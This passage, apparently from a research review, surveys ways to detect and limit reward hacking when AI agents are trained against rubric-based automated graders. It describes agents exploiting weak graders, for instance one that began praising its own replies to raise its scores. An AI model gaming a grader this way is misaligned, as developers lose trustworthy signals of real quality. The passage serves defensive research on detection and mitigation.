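The most obvious remedy is a stronger grader, which roughly halved the loss of overall quality in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments but costs much more to run. Stopping training early is cheaper, but the developer has to know when to stop. The weak grader's scores were no help in deciding this, because they kept rising to the end, even after the answers had stopped improving.

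Mahmoud and colleagues propose a warning sign that needs no grader. They have the agent write answers with the criteria in its prompt, and then measure how probable those answers would be without the criteria:

$$\Delta = \text{average of } \big[\ln P(\text{answer} \mid \text{question}) - \ln P(\text{answer} \mid \text{question, criteria})\big]$$

$\Delta$ is a per-token average and is normally negative. As it approaches zero, the agent is increasingly answering as if it had seen the criteria. In all four main training runs, $\Delta$ peaked within 100 steps of when the three frontier models gave their highest scores, so it can help show when to stop training. But it measures only how well the agent has absorbed the criteria, so it can't detect a fault that the criteria leave out.

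Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, make reward hacking easier to study by giving the grader a known bias. Because they know what the agent might exploit, they can see when the exploitation starts. They use this to test an automated system that looks for signs of hacking in the training logs.

Another approach changes the list during training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random selection of criteria at each step, which makes it harder for the agent to tailor its answers to one fixed list. On average, though, the balance between the criteria stays about the same, so random omission won't fix a list that has almost no penalty for false claims. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair faulty lists before training, and presents this as an addition to methods such as dropout.

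Developers can also add a criterion for each exploit, but only after someone notices it. Sun and colleagues did this when their agent began to praise its own replies. Debate might help find exploits sooner. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), one model proposes a solution, another criticises it, and the first responds before a judge decides. The critic can raise a fault that no criterion covers, although the judge still has to recognise that the criticism is right.

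As a simpler safeguard, Sparrow's team repeatedly collected new ratings from people who talked to the latest version of the agent, and retrained the reward models on them. If the agent had found a new way to score well on the rule model without following the rule, raters could have seen it and marked it as a violation. A fixed list of rules with an automated grader lacks this check unless people regularly read the agent's current answers, including some without the list in front of them.
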